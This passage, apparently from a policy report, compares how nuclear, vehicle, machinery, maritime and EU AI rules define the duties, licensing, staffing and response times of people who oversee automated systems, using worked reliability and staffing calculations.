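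Supporters of shared criteria can reply that different applications can share criteria, but each must produce its own evidence. The designers of an alarm adviser and a mine drone both have to measure how often people succeed when the automation has failed, but three hundred successes with the adviser would prove nothing about the drone. EASA takes a similar position towards other countries' regulators, offering common terms and questions for them to adapt rather than expecting them to copy its model unchanged.

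Common criteria can help writers find omissions in a specification, even when no evidence transfers from one application to another. A specification with nothing on recovery from failure may look complete to its writers until they compare it with a list that includes recovery.

However, a shared list can also have omissions. In manufacturing, Mavridou and colleagues found that 39 of 43 safety requirements concerned the surroundings, such as the layout of a workspace that people share with robots. The nine criteria come mostly from studies of people who supervise or drive the machine, so none of them covers keeping bystanders clear of it. A factory robot, or an inspection robot that meets maintenance staff in a corridor, would need a tenth criterion for bystander safety.

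New evidence may also be impossible to obtain. The remote reactor might employ six supervisors in rotation. To reach 300 trials, each would have to repeat the exercise 50 times. After the first few they would expect the fault, so the owner could not use the results to justify claiming a 1% failure rate. The owner would do better to claim less reliability for the supervisor and more for equipment that engineers can test thousands of times.

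Findings about how people fail carry over between applications better than success rates. The experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice can't predict how often a reactor crew would follow it, but they are a good reason to test the crew with wrong advice. An applicant who wants to reuse a success rate from elsewhere should have to show that the task, the time available, the display and the operators' training are similar. The mine drone's developers could probably show this for a second mine, but a nuclear plant would have different hazards, operators and rules about where the machine may stop.

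## Nuclear regulation and the rules that assume a human acts

The NRC wrote most of its rules for plants where people turned the valves and read the gauges. The wording of those rules shows which jobs the NRC expected a person to do, but not whether people do those jobs well.

Some of these expectations are hard to find. Suppose one rule requires an operator to close a valve within ten minutes of an alarm, while another requires only that the valve close within ten minutes. Software could satisfy the second rule but not the first. A third rule might require confirmation at the valve that it has closed. Its writer probably pictured a technician there, although a camera might be enough.

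### A search through 500 guides

In June 2023 the NRC began to assess whether its rules and guidance could accommodate AI. It commissioned the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) to do the work and published the results in October 2024 as *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*.

The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes the method. SwRI started with the NRC's regulatory guides, which explain acceptable ways to meet its regulations and are often more detailed than the regulations themselves. For each guide it asked three questions:

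1. Can a plant use AI within the scope of the guide?
2. Is the guide flexible enough to allow this?
3. Does the guide give reviewers an adequate way to evaluate the AI?

SwRI then looked for conflicts in the regulations. Of more than 500 guides, 71 had potential gaps. They fell into eight categories.

| Category | What the guides assume or leave out |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | A person takes the action |
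| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | A person does the routine checks |
| Control-room habitability | People work in the control room |
| Training and human factors | The operator's role stays as it is |
| Radiation safety support | Certified professionals do certain tasks |
| Special computations | Too little guidance for judging AI calculations |
| Testing before and during start-up | AI systems may need additional tests |
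| Safety-related software | Adequate in general, but AI may need more guidance |

A guide that assumes a technician will do the work could stop a plant from using AI, or at least lead to a dispute over whether it can. A guide that gives no way to judge an AI calculation wouldn't stop a plant from using one, but the reviewer would have no standard for evaluating it. SwRI counted both as potential gaps, so the figure of 71 doesn't show how many guides would hinder the use of AI.

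### What the guides take for granted

Guides with implied manual actions refer indirectly to operators or technicians who perform a task. A person often does more than the guide requires. For example, a technician who confirms that a pump has started may also notice smoke or a strange noise, which a sensor that detects only whether the pump is running would miss. Whoever revises such a guide has to decide whether these extra observations were part of the task's purpose.

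The largest category, periodic testing, raises the same problem for routine checks. Automation could improve these checks, since software can test equipment far more often than staff can. If a valve fails unnoticed $\lambda$ times a year on average, and tests are $T$ years apart, the share of time it is broken is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests. Take a valve that fails once in ten years. If a technician tests it every three months and finds every failure, it is broken about 1.25% of the time. Weekly automatic tests would cut that to about 0.1%.

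But suppose the automatic test misses one failure in ten, such as a leak that a technician would have seen, and staff now inspect the valve only every two years. Those missed failures alone leave it broken for

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1 \times 2}{2} = 1\%$$

of the time, or about 1.1% in total. The plant would be testing 13 times as often for almost no benefit. These figures are invented, but they show why a guide should specify which failures a test has to find before it lets software replace the technician.

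The habitability guides describe how to give control-room staff clean air, enough oxygen and protection from radiation during an accident. SwRI suggested that guidance for autonomous plants could concentrate on protecting equipment, which the same methods generally protect already. That makes sense if nobody will need the room, but if the plant's fallback is to send someone in when the automation fails, the room has to be habitable during the kind of accident that would bring them there.

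SwRI left open two questions about training and human factors. The first is whether training should cover only the controls that humans still operate. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills suggests it should not, because the operator may have to take over tasks the machine normally does. The second is whether AI systems should include a switch that hands control to the operator in special circumstances. The operator would also need enough time and information to use it.

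### Most requirements leave open who acts

SwRI found that most regulatory requirements state what must happen without specifying a human role. The NRC concluded from the assessment that its framework is generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, called the regulations "fairly flexible" at an event covered in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

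There are exceptions. The regulations require physics-based models for emergency core cooling and fracture toughness, so a plant can't simply replace those models with a trained network. The guides on radiation safety mirror binding requirements that reserve some tasks for certified professionals.

The most important exception concerns the reactor controls. According to the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), the Atomic Energy Act requires the agency to license any individual who manipulates a plant's controls. Older regulations also prescribe how many licensed operators a plant must have. US nuclear law therefore makes the operator's role explicit, and the hidden assumptions are mostly in the rules for the surrounding work. The licensing requirement also implicitly assumes that a person manipulates the controls.

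Flexible rules help a plant that wants to introduce AI but do little for the operator. If a rule requires only that an action be done, a plant can give the action to software and comply without deciding who will monitor the software. SwRI's three questions don't cover what work would remain for the operator or whether a person could do it, so AI could be found to fit the rules even if it left the operator with a badly designed job.

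### Guidance instead of new rules

SwRI advised the NRC to write general guides on issues common to many AI uses, rather than add AI provisions to existing guides one at a time. An NRC working group then considered what to do. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a presentation at a September 2025 workshop, gives the group's conclusions.

The group started from six SwRI recommendations. Four called for guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and AI calculations. The other two were to study other federal agencies' work and to run a pilot programme. None deals directly with the operator's duties, although implied manual actions come first on SwRI's list of gaps. The guidance on fail-safe design could still help operators. SwRI wanted AI systems to detect inputs very different from their training data, recognise abnormal outputs and stop errors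 from spreading.

The working group compared nine ways to proceed.

| Preferred | Less desirable |
|---|---|
| A technical report | Revising the guides one by one |
| A research information letter | Relying on consensus standards for AI |
| Interim staff guidance | Changing nothing |
| A desk guide for NRC staff | Starting a new rulemaking |
| One regulatory guide for all AI | |

It recommended choosing the type of document to suit each subject area, starting with those where AI is likely to be used first, such as online monitoring. For example, a desk guide might help inspectors but would be little use to someone writing a cybersecurity plan.

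Nothing in the left-hand column would bind a plant. The group based its choice on the known uses of AI and the maturity of the technology, and it is reasonable not to set rules for systems that few plants have tried. However, this choice means the NRC's AI work is unlikely to produce an explicit operator rule soon. Dennis also reported that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

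The NRC published a new AI strategic plan five days after the workshop and held another workshop on 15 September 2026, which covered the agency's own uses of AI and progress on regulatory questions. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists both among the agency's accomplishments, but it lists no general AI guide or AI rule. The agency is also working with French and German organisations on software that analyses written reports of plant events, which helps regulators with their own work and doesn't concern the control room. Searches for these efforts now need to include "super intelligence" as well as AI.

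### Part 53 sorts plants by what they need from people

Instead, rules for new reactor designs have addressed the operator explicitly. A 2019 law required the NRC to create a licensing framework for all reactor technologies. The result, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*. Applicants may still use the older frameworks. The lawyer Tison Campbell (2026) points out in *Navigating Nuclear* that probabilistic risk assessment is much more central to Part 53 than to those frameworks. The assessment helps determine whether a plant's safety depends on its operators.

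Section 53.725, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, divides plants into two classes. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can limit the harm from an accident without human help, and every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". A self-reliant plant has to meet five criteria in section 53.800, *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*:

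1. The plant meets its safety criteria without any credited human action.
2. The risk assessment shows that it can handle the analysed events without human action.
3. The function allocation does not rely on credited human action for any safety function.
4. Credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures do not credibly require anyone to operate the plant by hand.
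5. The analysis finds no important human action needed for defence in depth, the practice of providing several layers of protection.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding, because operators' mistakes may still endanger a plant that doesn't need operators. The emergency cooling at Three Mile Island was working until the operators cut it back. A similar system would fail this criterion today unless something prevented operators from making that mistake.

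The criteria also contain no time limit. The unattended reactor in the earlier example needed no human action for 24 hours. If someone then had to refill a tank to prevent an accident, the plant would not seem to qualify as self-reliant, even if the grace period were longer.

Part 53 treats AI like any other automation, which it defines as a device or system that partially or fully accomplishes a function or task. The definition covers both thermostats and neural networks. The first three criteria for a self-reliant plant might allow an owner to give the operator's safety tasks to an AI system, since they exclude only human action. Under the fourth, the owner would have to show that an AI failure would not credibly require manual operation, which would be hard without a way to quantify how often the AI fails. A simple backup device would make this much easier to show.

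Both classes must meet section 53.730, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. An applicant must describe the roles of people and automation in a concept of operations, and assign each safety function to human action, automation or other features of the plant. Operators must have displays that show directly whether relief valves are open or closed, a lesson from Three Mile Island. They must also be able to shut the reactor down immediately "from their location" and to get an engineer's advice in situations that procedures and training don't cover.

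These provisions address several of the nine criteria proposed earlier, including role, information and means of intervention. They don't set a maximum response time or a minimum rate for detecting automation errors. The applicant must supply those figures where they matter, and the NRC must judge them.

### The generally licensed reactor operator

A self-reliant plant still has operators, but Part 53 licenses them differently. Operators at an interaction-dependent plant each apply for an individual licence, whereas section 53.810, *Generally licensed reactor operators*, grants a general licence to anyone at a self-reliant plant whose job may involve handling the reactor controls and who complies with its conditions. The plant reports their names to the NRC once a year.

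The licence covers only the plant or plants where the person works, and it lapses when they leave the job, under section 53.820 (*Cessation of individual applicability*). The NRC can suspend it if the operator breaks the rules or endangers the plant. Operators must follow the plant's procedures, stay free of alcohol and impairing drugs at work, and notify the NRC within 30 days of a felony conviction.

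Within those limits, they may operate the controls, direct other licensed operators and supervise changes to the reactor core. In an emergency, they may also approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it and no adequate permitted action is apparent.

The job of a generally licensed reactor operator is closer to emergency management than to controlling the reactor. Under section 53.805, *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, the facility licensee must ensure that these operators can evaluate emergency conditions, shut down the reactor, direct staff, carry out the emergency plan, notify the authorities and judge whether equipment is fit for service.

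The plant writes the training and examination programmes, which the NRC approves, and decides how often to retest operators. Section 53.815, *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, requires practice at the controls of the plant or a simulator. An operator who fails a retest must stop work until they complete any necessary retraining and pass another test. The plant also needs a programme to maintain operators' proficiency and restore it if it lapses.

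The staffing plan must provide enough of these operators "to continually monitor the operations of fueled reactors", a duty that is harder to reconcile with the evidence on monitoring. At a self-reliant plant, people would be watching for problems that the plant is designed to handle without them. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. Requiring it by rule does not make people better at it, though alarms and short spells at the screen might help.

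### An explicit rule can reduce a duty

Part 53 defines the operator's role more explicitly than a rule that only assumes someone will act, but in several respects it sets lower requirements for the operator. At self-reliant plants, operators work under a general licence instead of individual ones. Interaction-dependent plants must support their proposed number of operators with human factors analyses, but the corresponding paragraph for self-reliant plants does not require this.

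The clearest example is load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, such as demand from the grid. The NRC's older operating rules do not permit it. Part 53 allows it under section 53.740, *Facility licensee requirements*, if a licensed operator, an automated control system, or a protection system set to act earlier than usual can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safe operation. The plant can therefore change its output without a person approving each change.

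This is a reasonable exchange if the automatic refusal is reliable. The refusal also matters for security, because the demand signal comes from outside the plant and an attacker might forge it. The provision does not require separate automated control systems for receiving demands and refusing dangerous ones. A single computer that did both could comply, leaving the plant with a single point of attack unless the NRC's security rules or design review prevented it.

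Whether a lighter duty reduces safety depends on the plant. If no human action or error can cause significant harm, extensive operator examinations would add cost but little safety. But if the analysis behind that claim is wrong, the plant will be less prepared. The fourth criterion reduces this risk by requiring the applicant to analyze operators' mistakes as well as their usefulness.

### Part 57 and the operator-independent plant

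On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed another framework, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. Microreactors are very small reactors that could supply remote communities or military bases, and some are transportable.

Part 57 was still a proposal in October 2026. An executive order set a deadline of 23 November for the NRC's final rule, but in May *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026) gave 1 December as the estimated publication date. In October the NRC completed a different reactor rule, which lets applicants reuse data from military and Department of Energy projects, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

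To qualify for Part 57, a reactor must contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium. The applicant must also show that a severe accident would expose nobody outside the controlled area to more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts). The NRC calls a plant operator-independent if it can stay below that dose without operator action, and operator-dependent otherwise. Staff at an operator-independent plant may work under a general licence.

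| | Part 53, self-reliant | Part 57, operator-independent | Part 57, operator-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a person gets a licence | By holding the job and meeting the conditions | By holding the job and meeting the conditions | By individual application to the NRC |
| Training programme | NRC approves it | NRC inspects it but does not approve it | NRC approves it |
| Examination programme | Plant designs it, NRC approves it | Plant designs it, NRC approves it | Plant designs it, NRC approves it and decides on each licence |
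| Fitness for duty (alcohol, drugs, fatigue) | NRC rules | Plant may be able to write its own programme | NRC rules |

The NRC would require medical examinations for individually licensed operators but not for those with a general licence, because it does not expect the second group to perform any safety function.

Part 57 also draws the line between classes differently. Under Part 53, the class depends on whether people are needed and whether their errors could disable the safety features. Part 57 bases operator independence only on whether people are needed to stay below the dose limit. The proposal addresses errors separately, applying human factors principles wherever an operator must act to meet the limit or a credible mistake could push the dose above it.

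According to the slides by Dickson and colleagues, a plant may write its own fitness-for-duty programme if it does not rely on operator action to meet the dose limit "or" if no credible operator or maintenance error could cause the dose to exceed it. Read literally, the "or" would let a plant write its own alcohol rules even if a drunk operator could cause a serious release. The NRC may well have intended to require both conditions, and slides are not law, but the final text should make clear whether both are required.

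Elsewhere, the NRC warns that members of a small crew at a remote site may be reluctant to report one another, and that random drug tests are easy to predict when only a few people work there. It suggests having people outside the team observe by video, and would require some sites to join a shared testing pool.

### Remote work and several reactors

The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* page lists remote monitoring, remote operation and autonomous operation among the features that applicants could include and would have to cover in their safety analysis reports. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* notes that the agency asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, so some questions remain unsettled.

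Part 57 would also require operators to be able to start a shutdown immediately. A remote operator could do this only while the data link works, so the reactor would need an automatic fallback.

The economic case for letting one person watch several reactors is strong. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and training. Ten microreactors with separate operators would need 42 people, while one shared post would need 4.2. For a reactor that powers a village, this difference could decide whether the project is affordable.

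The NRC considers the fixed staffing numbers in its older rules unsuitable for most microreactors. Each applicant would instead propose a staffing plan supported by human factors analysis. The NRC would approve the plan as part of the licence, so the owner could not later add reactors to an operator's workload without an amendment.

A good plan would have to cover the worst case. Suppose an earthquake shuts down all ten reactors, and the operator needs 15 minutes for each one to check its condition, call the local authorities and send a technician. The operator would not get to the tenth reactor for two and a quarter hours. The delay might cause no radiation exposure if the plants really are operator-independent, but people living near the tenth reactor would hear nothing official until then. For plants with several reactors at one site, the draft guidance already tells applicants to analyse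 accidents that affect them all, with an earthquake as the likely example. The staffing analysis should use the same event.

Part 57 would require applicants to consider safety and security together during design and to have a cybersecurity programme with a "consequence-based approach", meaning that protection depends on how much harm an attack could do. This approach suits a small reactor with little radioactive material, but the level of protection depends heavily on which harms count as consequences. An attack that safely shut down ten reactors might release no radioactive material and still cut power to ten communities. If an applicant counted only radiation doses, the programme could leave the shared control link poorly protected.

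### Objections to Part 57

The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia asked the NRC to reconsider the proposal. Their *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026) calls many of the designs largely untested and objects that the NRC would leave too many standards to the companies it regulates. The attorneys general want explicit technical criteria, and argue that the agency should slow down if it doesn't yet know enough to write them.

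Their criticism covers the whole proposal, but it applies well to the operator provisions. Applicants would propose their own staffing levels and examination methods, and some could write their own fitness-for-duty programmes. Two plants with similar reactors could have quite different operators, and outsiders would have few fixed benchmarks for judging either.

The attorneys general also object that applicants could choose between stricter and looser ways of meeting the entry criteria. For the dose limit, an applicant may analyse either the worst accident that physics allows, however unlikely, or the worst one credible for the design. Because the same limit determines whether a plant is operator-independent, this choice could affect how much training and supervision its operators get. An applicant whose plant meets the limit only for the credible accident should have to explain why no operator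 is needed in the worst physically possible one.

Before these comments arrived, the NRC had argued that lighter requirements are justified because the eligible reactors could do little harm and their operators would not have to prevent it. Jeremy Bowen, who heads its advanced reactor office, compared the risk to that of research and test reactors, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that uncertain regulation drives investors away. The NRC would keep its power to approve staffing plans and examinations, and to inspect training.

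That answer works well for accidents an applicant has analysed but less well for unforeseen ones, where the proposal relies on operators more than one would expect from its categories. The NRC admits that it cannot predict every scenario, and would therefore let generally licensed operators depart from licence conditions in an emergency, as senior operators can at today's plants. It also expects that at some plants "very long periods" may pass before anyone has to move the reactor controls by hand. The operators with the lightest formal requirements could therefore face the most unfamiliar decision. Unannounced drills in which the safety analysis turns out to be wrong would be a sensible condition of that authority.

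Supporters of case-by-case review can fairly reply that it lets the NRC ask harder questions about unusual plants, and that a rigid rule would not account for unforeseen events either. But this takes experienced reviewers, and the agency is losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. An inspector can enforce a fixed staffing number by counting the people in the control room, but judging a staffing plan for ten reactors takes a reviewer who can recognise a weak human factors analysis.

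## Operator rules for vehicles, aircraft, ships, machinery and high-risk AI

California legislators debating robotaxis in 2026 also had to choose between a fixed staffing ratio and case-by-case judgement. Their bill, SB 1246, at first required one remote worker for every three vehicles. *SB 1246*, the California Legislature's analysis of amendments to the bill, records a change to one for every five. By July the bill no longer contained a ratio, and the law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026 addresses staffing in other ways.

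Lawmakers elsewhere face the same questions but use different words for the operator. Someone who supervises a machine from a distance is a remote driver or remote assistant in California, a supervisor in EU machinery law and possibly a ship's master at sea. In the EU's AI Act, "operator" means a company or other body that makes, supplies or uses the system, so the person supervising it is usually not the operator.

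### Remote drivers and remote assistants in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. The rules define remote drivers, who control the vehicle in real time, separately from remote assistants, who advise it.

Remote drivers must meet stricter requirements than remote assistants. A remote driver needs a DMV permit, at least three years with a valid licence and no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. Anyone who has more than one violation point or was at fault in a crash that injured somebody is ineligible. The company must describe how it will limit fatigue, and remote drivers of heavy trucks must follow the same limits on working hours as truckers. A remote assistant needs a valid driver's licence and training for each type of request. The section on assistants sets no limit on hours, and assistants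 at the truck company Aurora work 12-hour shifts.

In explaining its rules, the California DMV (2025) compared a remote driver to a test driver who sits in the car. That comparison justifies strict requirements for people who steer, but not necessarily light ones for people who advise. The assistant whose wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin did not steer the car, but the error had much the same effect as a driver's mistake.

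The DMV also changed its definition of an assistant while drafting the rules. The first version let an assistant command the vehicle to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop. Companies objected that this did not match the industry's own definitions, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. In the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft, the assistant instead alerts the driving system that it needs to fall back. Yet the adopted rules still require every assistant to be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop, which goes beyond the advisory role in the definition.

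That stop is "in its current travel path", so an assistant who uses the required power to intervene can leave a car in the middle of the road. This is reasonable if the car is about to hit someone. During the San Francisco power cut, however, stationary cars were the problem, and an assistant would have needed a way to move them. The rules cover this when a police officer or firefighter is present, because staff must be able either to let that person move the car or to make it move as that person directs.

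Companies have to monitor each driverless vehicle and its data link continuously, using a redundant network, and explain what will happen if the link fails. The draft also requires them to report average and maximum latency, response times and their approach to cybersecurity. It sets no limit on latency, so a company with a one-second delay could comply if it described its tests well enough to satisfy the DMV.

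The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which covers vehicles in commercial service, applies the same requirements to their remote staff. It also defines a "fallback-ready user", who sits in the driver's seat and must be receptive to a request to take over. The definition does not specify a response time in seconds.

### Thirty seconds to answer the phone

Since 1 July 2026, companies running driverless cars in California have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have situation awareness of the car. An official beside the car must also be able to reach someone within 30 seconds through a voice device in the car.

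The limit addresses the long holds during the San Francisco power cut, and it should be affordable. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo that night, lasting about 150 minutes in all. If those calls had arrived at random over three hours, and each had taken as long to handle as the original call lasted, standard queueing theory suggests that three people dedicated to the phone would have answered about 95% within 30 seconds, and four about 99%. Calls would bunch more closely in a real emergency, but this is still a small team for a fleet of thousands.

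California's rule sets a time limit for answering the phone but none for moving the car. It also sets no time limit for answering requests from the cars themselves, which caused the original backlog. For those requests, a company only has to describe how it decides how many assistants it needs.

The DMV also gives companies two minutes to act on an emergency geofencing message, in which officials tell them to keep vehicles out of an area. A company meets this deadline by sending the instruction to its fleet, though a car already stuck in the area may not be able to follow it.

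The *SB 1246* analysis by the Assembly Committee on Transportation describes the 30-second rule but cites no study to support it. The limit is easier to defend as a standard of service than as a measure of competence. Few people would want a fire crew to wait longer, but an assistant who answers at once may need another minute to find the right car and understand the scene, so a company could meet the limit before the assistant knows anything useful. An inspector would have to test the requirement for situation awareness separately, perhaps by asking the assistant what is in front of the car.

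The new rules also give the DMV penalties it is more likely to use. Under its 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which would be a drastic response to a few slow answers. It can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or area of operation, or require a person in the car.

### The numbers that California dropped

SB 1246 takes effect on 1 July 2028. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists several new duties. Companies must immediately send a technician when there is a crash or other incident, or when an emergency official asks for one. If a failure affects the whole fleet, they must tell local authorities where the cars are and what state they are in. Companies also need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions.

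The last duty might have helped with the power cut, but that depends on how a company works out the maximum. If the maximum is the number of sessions its staff can handle, a company with too few assistants would already comply. If it is the number of cars that could need help at once, the company would have to plan for a power cut.

The dropped staffing ratio would have been simpler to enforce. To support its discussion of a one-to-five ratio, the committee cited a study by Bogg and Birrell, which found that one person could supervise five to seven automated vehicles effectively and performed best with five. Supervisors could cope with up to nine for a short time, but with only three they tended to micromanage and mistook normal driving for a fault.

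However, the study tested people who watched vehicles continuously. Waymo's assistants don't watch their cars between requests, so the result is weak evidence of how many cars they can help. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the earlier one-to-three ratio ignored measures such as requests per hour. The think tank opposes the bill generally, but it is right on this point, because the number of requests determines how many assistants a fleet needs.

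With 3,000 cars on the road, a rule of one operator for every five cars would have required 600 people on duty, compared with about 70 at Waymo. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars and a power cut, keeping pace in the worst hour took 50 operators, or one for every 20 cars. A one-to-five rule would have provided 200, four times as many as necessary. That could have prevented the queue, but the operators would have been busy only about 6% of the time in an ordinary hour.

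Legislators also weakened the deadline for technicians. The bill first gave them ten minutes to reach the scene, and a later version allowed 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. The enacted version only requires the DMV to publish guidelines on "reasonable" response times by July 2028. The transportation committee had objected that traffic makes a maximum time unrealistic, but the 90% target already allowed for one late response in ten. It was probably the best-designed threshold in the bill, although the 20-minute limit would still have needed supporting evidence.

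A June version of the bill also required any outside firm supplying technicians to employ at least 50 of them, a number with even less support. The *SB 1246* analysis by the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance called this minimum "seemingly arbitrary" for public safety, since a small towing company nearby might clear the road sooner. The committee saw a possible benefit for employment.

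The enacted law requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. An earlier version applied similar conditions to remote assistants, who do nearly all the remote work. The final requirements therefore affect few people, and Waymo can still employ assistants in the Philippines.

Local governments may seek up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes, according to Legal 500. The 40-minute delay that a Waymo car caused an ambulance in San Francisco would presumably count, but a 25-minute delay would not, even though it could easily be fatal. The limit seems to reflect how long a tow truck takes to arrive, because an earlier version of the rule gave companies five minutes to move a car that could still drive and 30 minutes if it needed towing.

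### EU machinery and the supervisor who may not steer

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, takes a different approach to remote control. It applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines such as warehouse robots and driverless forklifts. Autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function, which lets a person, known as the supervisor, receive information and alerts from a distance and give a few commands.

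Through this function, the supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. A supervisor who thinks the machine has chosen a poor route cannot steer it along a better one. This restriction protects people near the machine from a remote supervisor who has misunderstood the scene. It also limits what an intruder could do with the supervisor's account, but the account still needs protection because an intruder could start the machine.

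The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is moving and working, and alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention. The alert requirement is demanding, since a machine that could recognise every unforeseen situation would have little need for a supervisor. The regulation does not set a maximum delay for the information, a minimum share of dangers the machine must detect, or a time limit for the supervisor's response.

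The regulation also allows these commands only when the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. Read literally, this applies to the stop command too, so a supervisor whose camera has failed could not stop the machine just when stopping it seems wisest. The drafters probably wanted to prevent blind starts and movements. A sensible design would stop the machine automatically when the camera fails.

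If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not operate. This provides a clear fallback when the supervision system fails, but it does not guarantee that anyone is watching. The regulation describes supervision as remote and "non-permanent", so the function can be active while the supervisor attends to another machine or takes a break. It also sets no limit on the number of machines per supervisor. Someone supervising 40 robots could comply on an ordinary day and be overwhelmed when the warehouse network fails.

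EU legislators deliberately leave most numerical limits out of product laws. They set general duties, and standards bodies then work out technical ways to meet those duties, so a forklift and a cleaning robot can have different limits. But a company that builds a machine before a suitable standard exists has to choose its own limits and justify them.

### The master ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. It covers cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage and has been available for voluntary use since 1 July, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). States can now use it to decide what they will accept from ships under their flag, but the code itself does not require them to.

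The code keeps the role of ship's master, but the master does not necessarily have to be on the bridge. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* explains that the master has overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. The master may then work in a remote operations centre on land. If crew or other people are on the ship, the master should be on board too, according to the trade site Infomarine.

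A ship always has a master, so it is clearer who is in charge than under many rules for cars. In a robotaxi centre where several assistants take requests in turn, there may be nobody responsible for one car throughout its journey. A master can still face the authority-responsibility mismatch that Neogi and colleagues described in aviation, for example if software changes the ship's course and the master learns of it later.

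The code lets a flag state, the country where a ship is registered, treat the remote centre as closely associated with the bridge and as part of the machinery space. A rule written for someone on the bridge might then apply to someone at a desk in another country. This avoids rewriting all the old rules, but it works less well when a rule depends on an unstated assumption that someone aboard will notice smoke or a strange noise. The implied manual actions in the NRC's guides raise the same problem.

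The centre also falls under the international security code for ships and ports. As a fallback, the code calls for emergency towing arrangements on autonomous ships of any size, whereas the ordinary rule applies to large ships. A drifting ship with nobody aboard can't pass a line to a tug in the usual way, and a better link would not solve that problem.

The code is goal-based, so it states what a ship must achieve and leaves much of the method open. It does not impose one response time on every master. A master may have plenty of time to respond when a slow ship is in open water, but very little when the same ship is in a narrow channel. To approve a centre, a flag state therefore needs a time budget for the hardest part of the route that assumes the link is at its worst.

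Responsibility for the ship also differs from legal liability for an accident. The lawyer Leite Neves da Luz notes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the code does not determine civil or criminal liability. According to gCaptain, an earlier IMO review listed liability as unresolved, along with the roles of masters and remote operators. A court might find the master, the shipowner or the software supplier liable, depending on national law and the facts.

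Outsiders have had little time to judge the code. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) assessed an advanced draft in June because the final text was not yet public. IMO plans a period of gathering experience with the voluntary code, and IFSMA, an international federation of shipmasters' associations, lists 2028 for the development of a mandatory version. Gathering experience first makes sense if states collect data on failed interventions and lost links as well as successful voyages.

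### Human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as some that help protect the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed both dates, according to the National Law Review.

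The person who oversees the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system safely. The company using the system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also support them, because a capable operator can still fail if managers discourage every interruption.

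Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires that the system enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Awareness alone may have little effect, since Stein found warnings less effective than practice with failing automation. A company could show every operator a slide about automation bias and plausibly claim to comply. The number of wrong outputs those operators detect in a test would be much better evidence, but the Act doesn't set a minimum.

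The one firm number in Article 14 applies to AI that identifies people from biometric data at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Suppose each person misses one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of false matches. Under the high-dependence formula, the second person's chance of a miss rises to 55% after the first has missed, so both will miss 5.5%.

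The benefit therefore depends mostly on the two people checking the match separately. An employer who wants that benefit should hide the first person's decision from the second. Even then, both may find the same false match convincing because the two faces look alike.

Article 14 has less direct influence on transport than its wording suggests. The Act leaves cars, aircraft and marine equipment largely to their own safety laws, and requires the EU to take requirements such as human oversight into account when it writes future rules under those laws. A robotaxi company therefore can't assume that a stop button designed for Article 14 would satisfy vehicle law, and a stop button would not help an aircraft in flight.

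### The four regimes on the same points

The status in the first row applies to every entry below it unless the entry gives another date.

| | California driverless vehicles | EU autonomous mobile machinery | IMO autonomous ships | EU high-risk AI |
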